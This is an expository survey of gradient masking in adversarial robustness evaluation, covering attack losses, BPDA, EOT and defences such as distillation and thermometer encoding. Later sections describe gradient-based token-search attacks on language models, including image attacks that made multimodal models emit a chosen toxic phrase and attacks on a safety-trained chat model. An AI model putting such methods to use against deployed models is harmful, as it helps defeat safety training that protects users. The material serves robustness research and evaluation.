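Papernot and colleagues built a defence with very large logit gaps in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender then deploys the second network with the temperature set back to 1. The paper claimed that this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network, and reduced the gradients the attack used by a factor of 10³⁰.

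The smaller gradients come from a saturated softmax, with outputs almost exactly 0 and 1. To be confident at a temperature of 100, a network must learn logits about 100 times larger than usual. At that temperature, a gap of 500 between two logits has the effect of a gap of 5, and the wrong class has a probability of 0.0067. When the defender resets the temperature to 1, the same gap gives the wrong class a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which single precision rounds to zero. The predictions stay the same because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change their order.

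Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) by computing gradients from the logits instead of the softmax outputs. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, on both distilled and ordinary networks. These attacks look for the smallest change that works and have no fixed budget, so we can infer little about robustness at a given ε from the success rate alone. But it does show that the distilled network's apparent resistance came from the softmax. The earlier finding that FGSM worked with a substitute network's gradients also supports this explanation.

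### Dividing the logits by a constant

An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and divide the logits by a constant before the softmax. This doesn't change any predictions, so any adversarial example for the rescaled network is also one for the original.

Croce and Hein tested the effect of rescaling the logits on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the attack work and gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

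Their results on the full test set show how large the error can be. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and still 79.67% after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. A logit-based loss lowered this to 41.16%. The network's designers had reported a similar figure, 43.17%, but testing with cross-entropy alone would have made the network look almost twice as robust.

Conversely, multiplying the logits of an ordinary network by 1,000 can make cross-entropy attacks fail without making the network any more robust.

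Dividing the logits by too large a constant pushes all K class probabilities toward 1/K, so the attack raises every wrong logit equally instead of concentrating on the one closest to overtaking the correct class. The best constant depends on the network and the input.

### The margin and DLR losses

The loss associated with Carlini and Wagner, usually called the CW loss, is the negative of the margin:

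CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin loss, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, contains no exponentials, so its gradient, ∇ₓz_i − ∇ₓz_y for the highest wrong class i, does not shrink as the model's confidence grows. The loss is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. If an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, the loss is therefore highest at a misclassified input, which is not guaranteed for cross-entropy.

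The CW loss grows with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradient. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient are unaffected by this scale unless the numbers become too large or too small to store. The scale matters more for attacks that step along the raw gradient or add the CW loss to other terms.

Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, removes the dependence on scale:

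DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying them by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and is positive only for a wrong one.

For logits (5, 3, 1), with the correct class first, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves DLR unchanged, since −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) is also −0.5. But computing the softmax of the larger logits involves e⁻²⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision because the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

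| Logits | Probability of second class | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.117 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (500, 300, 100) | 0 (rounded) | 0, with zero gradient | −200 | −0.5 |

On the 43 networks in the Auto-PGD comparison, average robust accuracy was 48.53% with DLR, slightly lower than with the margin loss and more than five points lower than with cross-entropy. The differences were larger on some individual networks. The margin loss left robust accuracy as much as 21 points higher than DLR did on one network, and never more than 5 points lower on any. Another network kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy, but a targeted version of DLR reduced it to zero.

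DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator contains the third-highest logit. If it used the second-highest instead, the loss would be exactly −1 for every correct prediction and have no gradient. The targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class, would have a similar problem when that class is in third place. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth, so the targeted version needs at least four classes.

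DLR can also rise without bringing the attack closer to a wrong prediction. If the logits change from (5, 3, 1) to (5, 3, −5), DLR improves from −0.5 to −0.2 while the margin stays at 2. DLR is also poorly suited to defenses such as deep neural rejection, where an adversarial example must avoid the rejection class as well as the correct class. On each of nine classifiers with random components, cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than DLR, so replacing cross-entropy everywhere would be a mistake.

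### Ballots and an unlimited budget

The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, which saturated without any defence, work on 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images of the bubbles that voters fill in. The study trained six types of model on two datasets, one with only blank and filled bubbles and one that also included ambiguous marks. Telling blank bubbles from filled ones is so easy that every model reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the first dataset. For ResNet-20, a standard convolutional network, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

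The study works through two images by hand. The first has logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and its computed gradient is zero. Because the gap is between 87 and 104, that result depends on the software discarding subnormal numbers. The second has a gap of 36.6 and a non-zero gradient, which the study treats as sound. But in single precision, a gap above 17 removes the correct class's term from the gradient, so this gradient could point the wrong way. The study counted only gradients that were zero in every entry, so it may have underestimated how many were unusable.

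The clearest evidence came from attacks with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other. No classifier that can output both classes should resist such an attack, yet Auto-PGD with cross-entropy often failed. ResNet-20 kept a robust accuracy of 100% when trained only on blank and filled bubbles, and 64.4% when the training set also included ambiguous marks. A small three-layer network kept 50% with either training set. When VGG-16, an older and larger convolutional network, was trained with the ambiguous marks, its robust accuracy fell to zero at 64/255 but rose to 45.3% at 255/255.

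Because DLR does not work with two classes, the study kept only its numerator, the CW loss. With this loss, all twelve models had zero robust accuracy at the unlimited budget. With two classes, both losses reach their maximum at the same input, so the difference must come from computing the gradient. The linear support vector machine, which never had a zero gradient on the bubbles, gave identical results with both losses at every budget.

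### Rescaling at every step

MIFPE, short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors", chooses a new scale for each input at each step. Yu and Xu proposed it in 2023. It divides the logits by Δ, the gap between the two highest, and then applies ordinary cross-entropy:

MIFPE = CE(T · z/Δ, y), with T = 1

The gap between the top two logits is then always 1, so the softmax cannot saturate while the prediction is correct. For logits (500, 300, 100), Δ is 200 and the scaled logits are (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), which give the two wrong classes probabilities of 0.24 and 0.09. The attack treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. If it differentiated through Δ, the loss of a two-class network would have no gradient, because the scaled gap is always 1.

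Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether T = 1 is the best choice. They focused on the part of the gradient that brings the second-highest logit closer to the highest, and assumed a fixed upper limit on its rounding error. The relative error is then smallest when the factor in front of this part is largest. For a correctly classified input, the factor is

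(T/Δ) · (1 − p_y)

where p_y comes from the scaled logits. Raising T increases the first factor but makes the softmax more confident, which decreases the second. Their version, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best T before every step.

Their theory predicts little improvement. With two classes, the product is proportional to T/(1 + eᵀ), which peaks at T = 1.28, only 3.5% above its value at T = 1. With ten classes and all nine wrong logits tied, it peaks at T = 2.1, 43% above its value at T = 1. Neither gain should matter much, because single precision's relative error is only about one part in ten million.

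The measured gains were also small. Across 30 networks, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points compared with MIFPE, and on the two ImageNet networks it did slightly worse. GAMA-PGD, an attack that compares probabilities instead of logits, beat T-MIFPE on four networks. Yu, Xu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, although their theory also covers targeted ones.

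MIFPE and T-MIFPE both clearly improved on cross-entropy. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, robust accuracy after 100 steps was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.15% with MIFPE and 40.12% with T-MIFPE. On the other networks, T-MIFPE improved on cross-entropy by up to 3.81 points. For 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps.

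The paper attributes cross-entropy's weakness to floating-point error, but its results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The CW loss avoids the error because it uses no softmax, yet T-MIFPE beat it on 29 of the 30 networks. The exception was Atzmon and colleagues' network, where saturation is known to be severe and the CW loss reached 40.07%. T-MIFPE may have done better on the others because it depends on all the wrong classes, while the CW loss depends only on the highest-scoring one.

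### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can also mislead an attack even when it isn't small or badly rounded. The CW loss has one term that raises the highest wrong logit and another that lowers the correct logit. If the gradients of these terms point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, even if only the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) named this effect.

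They illustrate it with a single input value x, which starts at 0 and may change by up to 2 in either direction. The correct class has logit z₁ and the other class z₂. Following the CW loss takes x to +2, where the prediction is still correct, but the adversarial example is near −2. These functions behave in the same way:

z₁ = 3.5 − 1.5 · max(x, −0.2)
z₂ = 2 − x

At x = 0, moving right lowers z₁ at a rate of 1.5 and z₂ at a rate of 1. Lowering z₁ helps the attack more than lowering z₂ hurts it, so the gradient of the CW loss points right. At x = 2 the logits are 0.5 and 0, and the attack has failed because z₁ is still larger. Maximising z₂ alone would have moved x left, where z₂ reaches 4 and exceeds z₁, which stops rising at 3.8.

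The margin decomposition attack therefore starts with one term at a time. In their main experiments it works as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, maximise only the highest wrong logit. On every second restart, minimise only the correct logit instead.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, maximise the full CW loss.
4. In each stage, start with a step size of 2ε and reduce it gradually to zero.

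Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. On six of them, robust accuracy was more than 2 points lower under the new attack than under the best of four other untargeted attacks. The table shows the four networks with the largest differences between PGD and the new attack, and standard adversarial training for comparison. "DLR, many targets" aims at each wrong class in turn. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

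| Training method | PGD | DLR | Margin decomposition | DLR, many targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 37.53 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 51.82 | 42.16 | 37.29 | 36.65 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 35.94 | 34.19 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 38.55 | 36.61 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 51.22 | 44.70 | 44.52 | 44.45 |

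The first four methods rank well above standard adversarial training when tested with PGD, but all four rank below it when tested with AutoAttack. The ordinary CW loss was no better than PGD on these four, leaving the first network with 73.12% accuracy.

Margin decomposition's advantage largely disappears against attacks that try many targets. When it also targeted each wrong class in turn, it beat the corresponding DLR attack by at most 1.52 points and did slightly worse on five networks. An ensemble that included it improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.40 points. The experiments therefore support the diagnosis more strongly than the need for this particular attack.

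Longer steps alone explain little of margin decomposition's improvement over PGD. Margin decomposition and Auto-PGD both start with steps of 2ε, while the PGD used for comparison took fixed steps of ε/10. In Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still left the adversarial interpolation network at 71.40% accuracy. Ma and colleagues also ran ordinary 20-step PGD on the highest wrong logit alone, and on all four networks it succeeded more often than PGD on the full CW loss.

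DLR's partial success may have a similar cause. Differentiating DLR at a correctly classified input shows that the weight on the correct logit, relative to the weight on the second-highest, is

(z_π2 − z_π3) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

In the CW loss, the gradients on the correct logit and the largest other logit are always equal in size. In DLR, the gradient on the correct logit is half as large as the other when the logits are (5, 3, 1), with the correct class first, and almost zero by comparison when the second and third largest logits are nearly equal. The correct logit then has little influence on the DLR gradient, although it was the dominant term on these networks.

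### Why training causes the imbalance

Three of the six affected networks used label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this flattens the wrong logits and so weakens their gradients. They trained the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | Robust accuracy under PGD | Under margin decomposition |
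|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 10.86 and 5.83 points without making either network more robust to the stronger attack. Because nothing else about the training changed, this is good evidence that label smoothing can cause the problem. Ma and colleagues also offer explanations for the other three affected networks, which used different training methods, but they did not test those explanations in this way.

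They also propose the gradient imbalance ratio. It takes the input values on which the two terms disagree, adds up the gradient sizes separately for the values each term dominates, and divides the larger sum by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason to try another loss, but it does not measure how far robustness has been overestimated. One network trained with MART had a higher ratio than the network trained with sensible adversarial training, yet was 11 points more robust under margin decomposition. The ratio describes the gradient at one point, and it can fall as the attack moves.

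More computation did not solve the problem. PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts lowered the accuracy of the adversarial interpolation network only from 72.48% to 70.70%. Removing the limit on perturbation size did not reveal the problem either, because PGD then succeeded on every image, which it had not done on the ballot classifiers.

Switching to SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did not help either, because the loss itself was misleading. SPSA succeeded on only 24.8% of images against the adversarial interpolation network, fewer than PGD, but on 40.3% when it used the two-stage losses from margin decomposition. A gradient-free attack's failure to beat PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness if both use the same loss.

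## Components and inputs that have no usable derivative

A better loss does not help if a component between the input and the loss passes no usable gradient back. Many defences put a component like this in front of the network, one that rounds the pixel values, compresses the image or rebuilds it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is the network's gradient multiplied by the component's derivative, so if that derivative is zero, missing or misleading, the whole system's gradient is too.

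Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability makes them nonexistent or incorrect. They call gradients "vanishing or exploding" when a defence chains together so many operations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large by the time it reaches the input.

### Missing, zero and useless derivatives

A derivative measures how much the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. It does not exist where the output jumps. It also does not exist for text input, because nothing lies halfway between two words, so text cannot change by a tiny amount.

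Rounding has a derivative almost everywhere, but that derivative is zero. If a preprocessor rounds to the nearest 0.1, then 0.46, 0.54 and everything between them become 0.5, so small changes have no effect. The output jumps only at points such as 0.45 and 0.55, which an attack almost never hits exactly. The computed gradient is therefore zero, its sign is zero, and PGD doesn't change the input. Rescaling the logits can't fix this, because the gradient is zero even in exact arithmetic.

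A derivative can also exist, be non-zero and still be useless. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is a number computed from an input's distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean examples:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) )⁻¹

A detector from 2018 uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours in each layer of a network to estimate local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and flags inputs with unusually high values. Its designers tried to evade it with an attack that penalised high LID, but the attack never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient describes the distances to the input's current neighbours, while the attack may need to move the input towards different ones.

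Suppose an attack minimises a simpler quantity, the summed distance from x to its two nearest stored points, and the stored points are 0, 1, 3 and 3.1. At x = 1.2 the nearest two are 1 and 0, and the sum is 1.4. Gradient descent moves x left, where the sum never falls below 1. At x = 3.05 the sum is only 0.1, but the gradient at 1.2 does not depend on the points 3 and 3.1.

Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector by ignoring it. They generated images that the network misclassified with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 2% at ε = 0.015. (The designers had not intended LID as a defence, only as a way to study adversarial examples.)

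### Backward pass differentiable approximation

BPDA keeps the component and replaces only its derivative. In the simplest case, a defence computes f(g(x)), where f is an ordinary network and g is a preprocessor that changes its input only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a derivative of 1. The attack uses this derivative in place of that of g:

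∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

The attacker runs the input through the real preprocessor, computes the network's gradient at the preprocessed input, and applies that gradient to the original input. The straight-through estimator, an earlier method, gets gradients past non-differentiable parts of a network in the same way.

The linear toy classifier has a margin of 0.2 + 2(x₁ − 0.5) − (x₂ − 0.5), and the attack budget is 0.1. Suppose a preprocessor rounds both values to the nearest 0.1. The true gradient is then zero, so ordinary PGD never leaves (0.5, 0.5). With BPDA and a step size of 0.04, the attack moves to (0.46, 0.54), which the preprocessor rounds back to (0.5, 0.5). The margin is still 0.2, but the attack needed this step to get close enough to the rounding threshold for the next step to cross it. The second step reaches (0.42, 0.58), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6), where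 the margin is −0.1.

In its general form, BPDA works on a component anywhere in the network and can use any differentiable stand-in whose output is close to the component's. The identity is sometimes a bad choice. If a component computes 1 − x and then rounds the result, the identity's derivative has the wrong sign, so every step goes in the wrong direction. In that case, 1 − x without the rounding works as a stand-in.

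The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. If the attacker also used it in the forward pass, the attack would compute its loss and gradient for a different model, and the result might not fool the real one. If the stand-in is the identity, that model is the undefended network, and the preprocessor may undo the changes that fool it. When Athalye and colleagues used stand-ins in both passes, the attack was many times less effective than BPDA against one defence (thermometer encoding) and completely ineffective against another (PixelDefend).

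Each BPDA step follows a slightly wrong gradient, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. It can also fail because the stand-in is poor, so a failed BPDA attack is weak evidence of robustness. On ImageNet, it worked well against a set of five image transformations. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy in the designers' tests, but its accuracy fell to zero under attack at the smallest budget they had considered. Athalye and colleagues used the identity as the stand-in for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Two of the other transformations also make random choices, so for those they combined BPDA with EOT, which averages gradients over the choices.

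### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, like the markings that a rising column of mercury has passed. With l levels, position k of the code is

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, the value 0.66 is encoded as 1111110000 because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.6 but not 0.7. The designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

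The code for 0.66 is the same as for any other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7, so its derivative is zero. At ε = 0.031, an attacker can't change this code, because 0.66 can only move between 0.629 and 0.691. But if colour values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, more than half of them are close enough to a threshold to cross it. The attacker therefore still has many useful changes available, but the encoding removes the gradient that would help find them.

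For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives the true code, 1111110000. The paper prints the operation as rounding down, which would turn all ten entries into zeros. The stand-in has a derivative of 1 at the first six positions and 0 at the other four, so the attack sums the network's gradients for the six positions that are already on.

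This approximation is crude, but it was good enough to break the defence. Raising the value past 0.7 changes only the seventh position, where the stand-in's derivative is zero. Lowering it to 0.6 changes only the sixth, but in the stand-in, the first six all change together.

The designers had tested their networks with their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent, which works on the discrete codes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0%, and to 1% at half that ε. A second network combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which seven steps of the designers' attack generated the training examples. Its accuracy was 80% under their attack and 30% under BPDA.

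Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding appeared to raise accuracy by 30 points but actually lowered it by 20. Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to the weak attack used in training, which taught the network to resist that attack but not a stronger one. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the harm done by the weak training attack from any effect of the encoding.

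### Long computations

Some defences run a search or generation procedure on every input before classifying it. If each step is differentiable, an attacker can in principle unroll the procedure into one very deep network and compute the gradient through it. The chain rule then multiplies one factor per step. If every factor is 0.9, a thousand steps shrink the gradient to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which single precision rounds to zero. If every factor is 1.1, the gradient grows to about 10⁴¹, which is too large for single precision.

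PixelDefend uses a generative model trained to estimate how probable an image is. It starts from the input and chooses pixel values one at a time to build a more probable image within a small distance of the input, then passes this image to the classifier. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinarily trained classifier. It dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation needed to obtain them.

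BPDA avoids both problems because the attack runs PixelDefend forwards but never differentiates through it. The rebuilt image is always close to the input, so the attack can treat PixelDefend as the identity function when it computes gradients. Athalye and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 9%, but they had to use a related generative model with available trained weights, so they did not attack an exact copy of the original defence. When they added PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network, it provided no extra robustness.

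Reparameterisation is another way round a long computation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the preprocessor g leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attack then searches over z instead of x. Because f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), the attack doesn't need the derivative of g. For example, suppose g runs a slow search for the point on the unit circle closest to its input. Since g leaves points on the circle unchanged, the attacker can set h(z) = (cos z, sin z) and search over the angle z.

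Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST digits. It uses a generator G, trained to turn lists of random numbers z into realistic digits. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN uses gradient descent from several random starts to search for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, then classifies G(z) instead. Its designers had attacked it by differentiating through the unrolled search. Even with no limit on the ℓ2 distance, that attack fooled the weakest version only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.

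If the search were perfect, it would return every image that G can generate unchanged, and G could serve as h. The reparameterised attack therefore looks for a z that maximises

c · L(G(z), y) − ‖G(z) − x‖²

where L is the loss and c sets its weight against the distance from the original image. It needs to differentiate through the generator only once. With 50,000 steps per image, taking less than a minute, it succeeded every time. The average change was less than one and a half times as large as the undefended classifier required.

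These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so when Defense-GAN receives an image that G generated, it often returns a slightly different one that the network classifies correctly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and succeeded only 45% of the time within an ℓ2 budget of about 0.005 per pixel.

That 55% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A version of Defense-GAN with a perfect search has adversarial examples for every image tested, so any protection the real one has comes from errors in its search. Nobody designed these errors to resist an attacker, and an attack with a better stand-in might get past them. But the two attacks do not prove that adversarial examples exist for the remaining images. Later purifiers built on diffusion models also run long computations, and they add random noise.

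### Swapping tokens

With text, the input itself has no usable derivative. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more. It uses a look-up table to replace each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Everything after the look-up is differentiable, so the gradient with respect to an embedding exists. But an attacker who follows that gradient almost certainly ends up at a point that corresponds to no token. The attack budget for text also usually limits the number of tokens the attacker may change, instead of a distance.

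Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one symbol with another. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes this estimate in terms of embeddings:

estimated change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · ∇ₑL

One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible swap at every position. Measuring the true changes would take a separate forward pass for each swap, which is about a million passes for a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

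The estimate assumes that the loss is a straight line all the way from the old embedding to the new one. According to a bound in *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021), which uses the same approximation to sample from discrete distributions, the error is at most

(C/2) · ‖e_new − e_old‖²

where C limits how fast the gradient can change. Doubling the distance can therefore quadruple the error. An image attack can take steps as small as it likes and recompute the gradient after each one, but a token swap has to cover the whole distance in one jump.

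Suppose an embedding is a single number, the current token is at e = 0, and the loss is 2e − e². The gradient at 0 is 2. For a candidate token at 0.5, the estimated increase in loss is 1 and the true increase is 0.75. For a candidate at 3, the estimated increase is 6, but the loss falls by 3. Ranking candidates by the gradient estimate therefore puts the token at 3 far above the token at 0.5, even though only the token at 0.5 raises the loss.

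Adding up the estimates for several swaps introduces another error, because a linear approximation can't account for interactions between positions (*Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces*, 2022). In "a truly good film", changing either "truly" to "hardly" or "good" to "bad" makes the review negative, but changing both gives "a hardly bad film", which is mildly positive. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced this problem by recomputing the gradient after every change and keeping the ten most promising sequences of changes. Their attack on a character-level news classifier caused confident misclassifications in more than 90% of texts while changing at most a tenth of the characters. Rough estimates can thus be enough for an attack to succeed, at least with a small alphabet and a vulnerable classifier.

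Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how rough the estimates are for a modern language model, Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the model, and researchers use the same search methods for this as for attacks. One such method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then measures the true loss for a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the best.

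They replayed earlier GCG runs for 50 features, drew new swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded which swaps helped. A token near the top of this shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient was therefore a poor predictor of whether a swap would help, though it sometimes ranked an exceptionally good one near the top.

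The even spread in that test does not mean that the gradient is worthless, because every token tested had already made the shortlist. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among those with better ranks. They also drew tokens to which the model assigned high probability in context. Many of the improvements among these had middling ranks, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, were near the bottom, so GCG would never have tried them.

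The searches were also unreliable. Runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. ADAPT, a method that adds a gradient-free search at the start and mixes in swaps suggested by the model, reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. GCG therefore missed a better text in those cases, but the experiments covered only one model, and the searches were for high activations, not for errors.

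### Text problems with known solutions

A text attack can fail because the gradient is inaccurate or because the model is robust. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) separated these two explanations in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by testing attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force.

They placed many different token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text, up to a million when there were too many to try them all. For each sequence, they recorded which token GPT-2, a small language model, produced next. For example, the next token after "Barack" is nearly always "Obama", but a few unusual sequences lead to something else. They chose the rarest next token as the target, which appeared for about one sequence in a million. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced the target, and at least one was known to exist.

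The table shows the share of problems solved by each of two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, averaged over eight test sets. ARCA changes one token at a time, using gradients averaged over random substitutions, and GBDA optimises a probability distribution over tokens. In the lower rows, the attacks could use more tokens than the known solution needed.

| Tokens allowed | GBDA | ARCA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
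| As many as the known solution | 3.1% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 6.2% | 14.6% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 8.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 9.5% | 30.6% | 100% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better attack missed more than two thirds of the solutions. If one in a million inputs is a solution, a million random guesses would find one about 63% of the time, so random search is a serious alternative. In the same study, both attacks had mostly failed against a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. Those failures are weak evidence of that model's robustness, because the brute-force tests show that the attacks also fail when a solution is known to exist. Carlini and colleagues ran the brute-force tests only on GPT-2, which they considered easier to attack.

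They also attacked models that accept images alongside text. An image attack can use ordinary PGD because the output is differentiable with respect to the pixels. Within 500 steps, it made all four models produce a chosen toxic phrase in every trial, with average ℓ2 changes between 0.86 and 3.91. These results aren't directly comparable with those for text, because the image attack had no fixed budget, had many more values to change, and was run on different models. Still, the language models inside these systems were easy to steer through continuous inputs, which suggests that much of the difficulty with text lies in the search.

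Later methods do better on problems with known answers, but only on short texts. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a model's exact input from its output scores, a problem that always has an answer because the original input exists. Their algorithm, SODA, gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with periodic resets to escape local optima. On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method in a comparison that included GCG and ARCA, with similar limits on computing time.

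The average combines recovery rates that fall steeply as inputs get longer. SODA recovered every input of up to three tokens, 86.7% of those with seven and 13.6% of those with ten. On a model with 3 billion parameters and a vocabulary three times as large, it recovered every single-token input and none of the ten-token inputs. Finding one exact text is harder than finding any text with a given effect, so these rates are not estimates of how often attacks fail. But they show how quickly a gradient search over tokens can become less effective as the text gets longer.

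Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied the last step of such searches, where a continuous result has to become a real token. They reconstructed ten-token texts from the final internal states of GPT-2, one position at a time. Their algorithm uses gradient descent to adjust an embedding, which need not match any real token, until it reproduces the recorded state. It then tests real tokens in order of their distance from that embedding and keeps the first that also reproduces that state. At some positions the descent converged but the algorithm chose the wrong token. Most of these errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others.

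The algorithm recovered 66.9% of texts completely with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84%, so the wider choice of candidates, which the paper's summary credits for the improvement, explains only part of it. And 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so for the hardest tokens the search relies partly on brute force rather than the gradient.

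SIPIT, an existing method, relies less on the continuous search. At every step it moves to a real token, checks whether that token reproduces the state, and rules it out if it doesn't. It recovered all of the same 100 texts and was 27 to 47 times faster. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that their remaining errors came from checking real tokens too rarely, not from the shape of the loss surface.

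## Random models and rough loss surfaces

A component can have a proper derivative and still give an attack a gradient that is mostly noise. Some models make random choices when they run, so the same input yields a different gradient each time. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients. Other models are deterministic, but their loss surface is so rough that two almost identical inputs have very different losses or gradients. Averaging helps in both cases. The attacker averages over the model's random choices at a single input if the model is random, or over many nearby inputs if the loss surface is rough.

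### Averaging over random choices

Suppose a defence applies a randomly chosen transformation t to the input and then runs the classifier f. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, maximises the average loss over all the choices that the defence might make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n random draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

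The attacker makes new draws before every step. The same formula covers randomness inside the network.

Suppose the gradient for one input value has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across the model's random choices, and that the noise is normally distributed. The average of n samples then has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1·√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single sample has the right sign about 54% of the time, the average of 20 samples 67%, of 100 samples 84%, and of 400 samples 98%.

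Each sample needs its own forward and backward pass, and halving the noise takes four times as many samples. An attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step computes 2,000 gradients per image.

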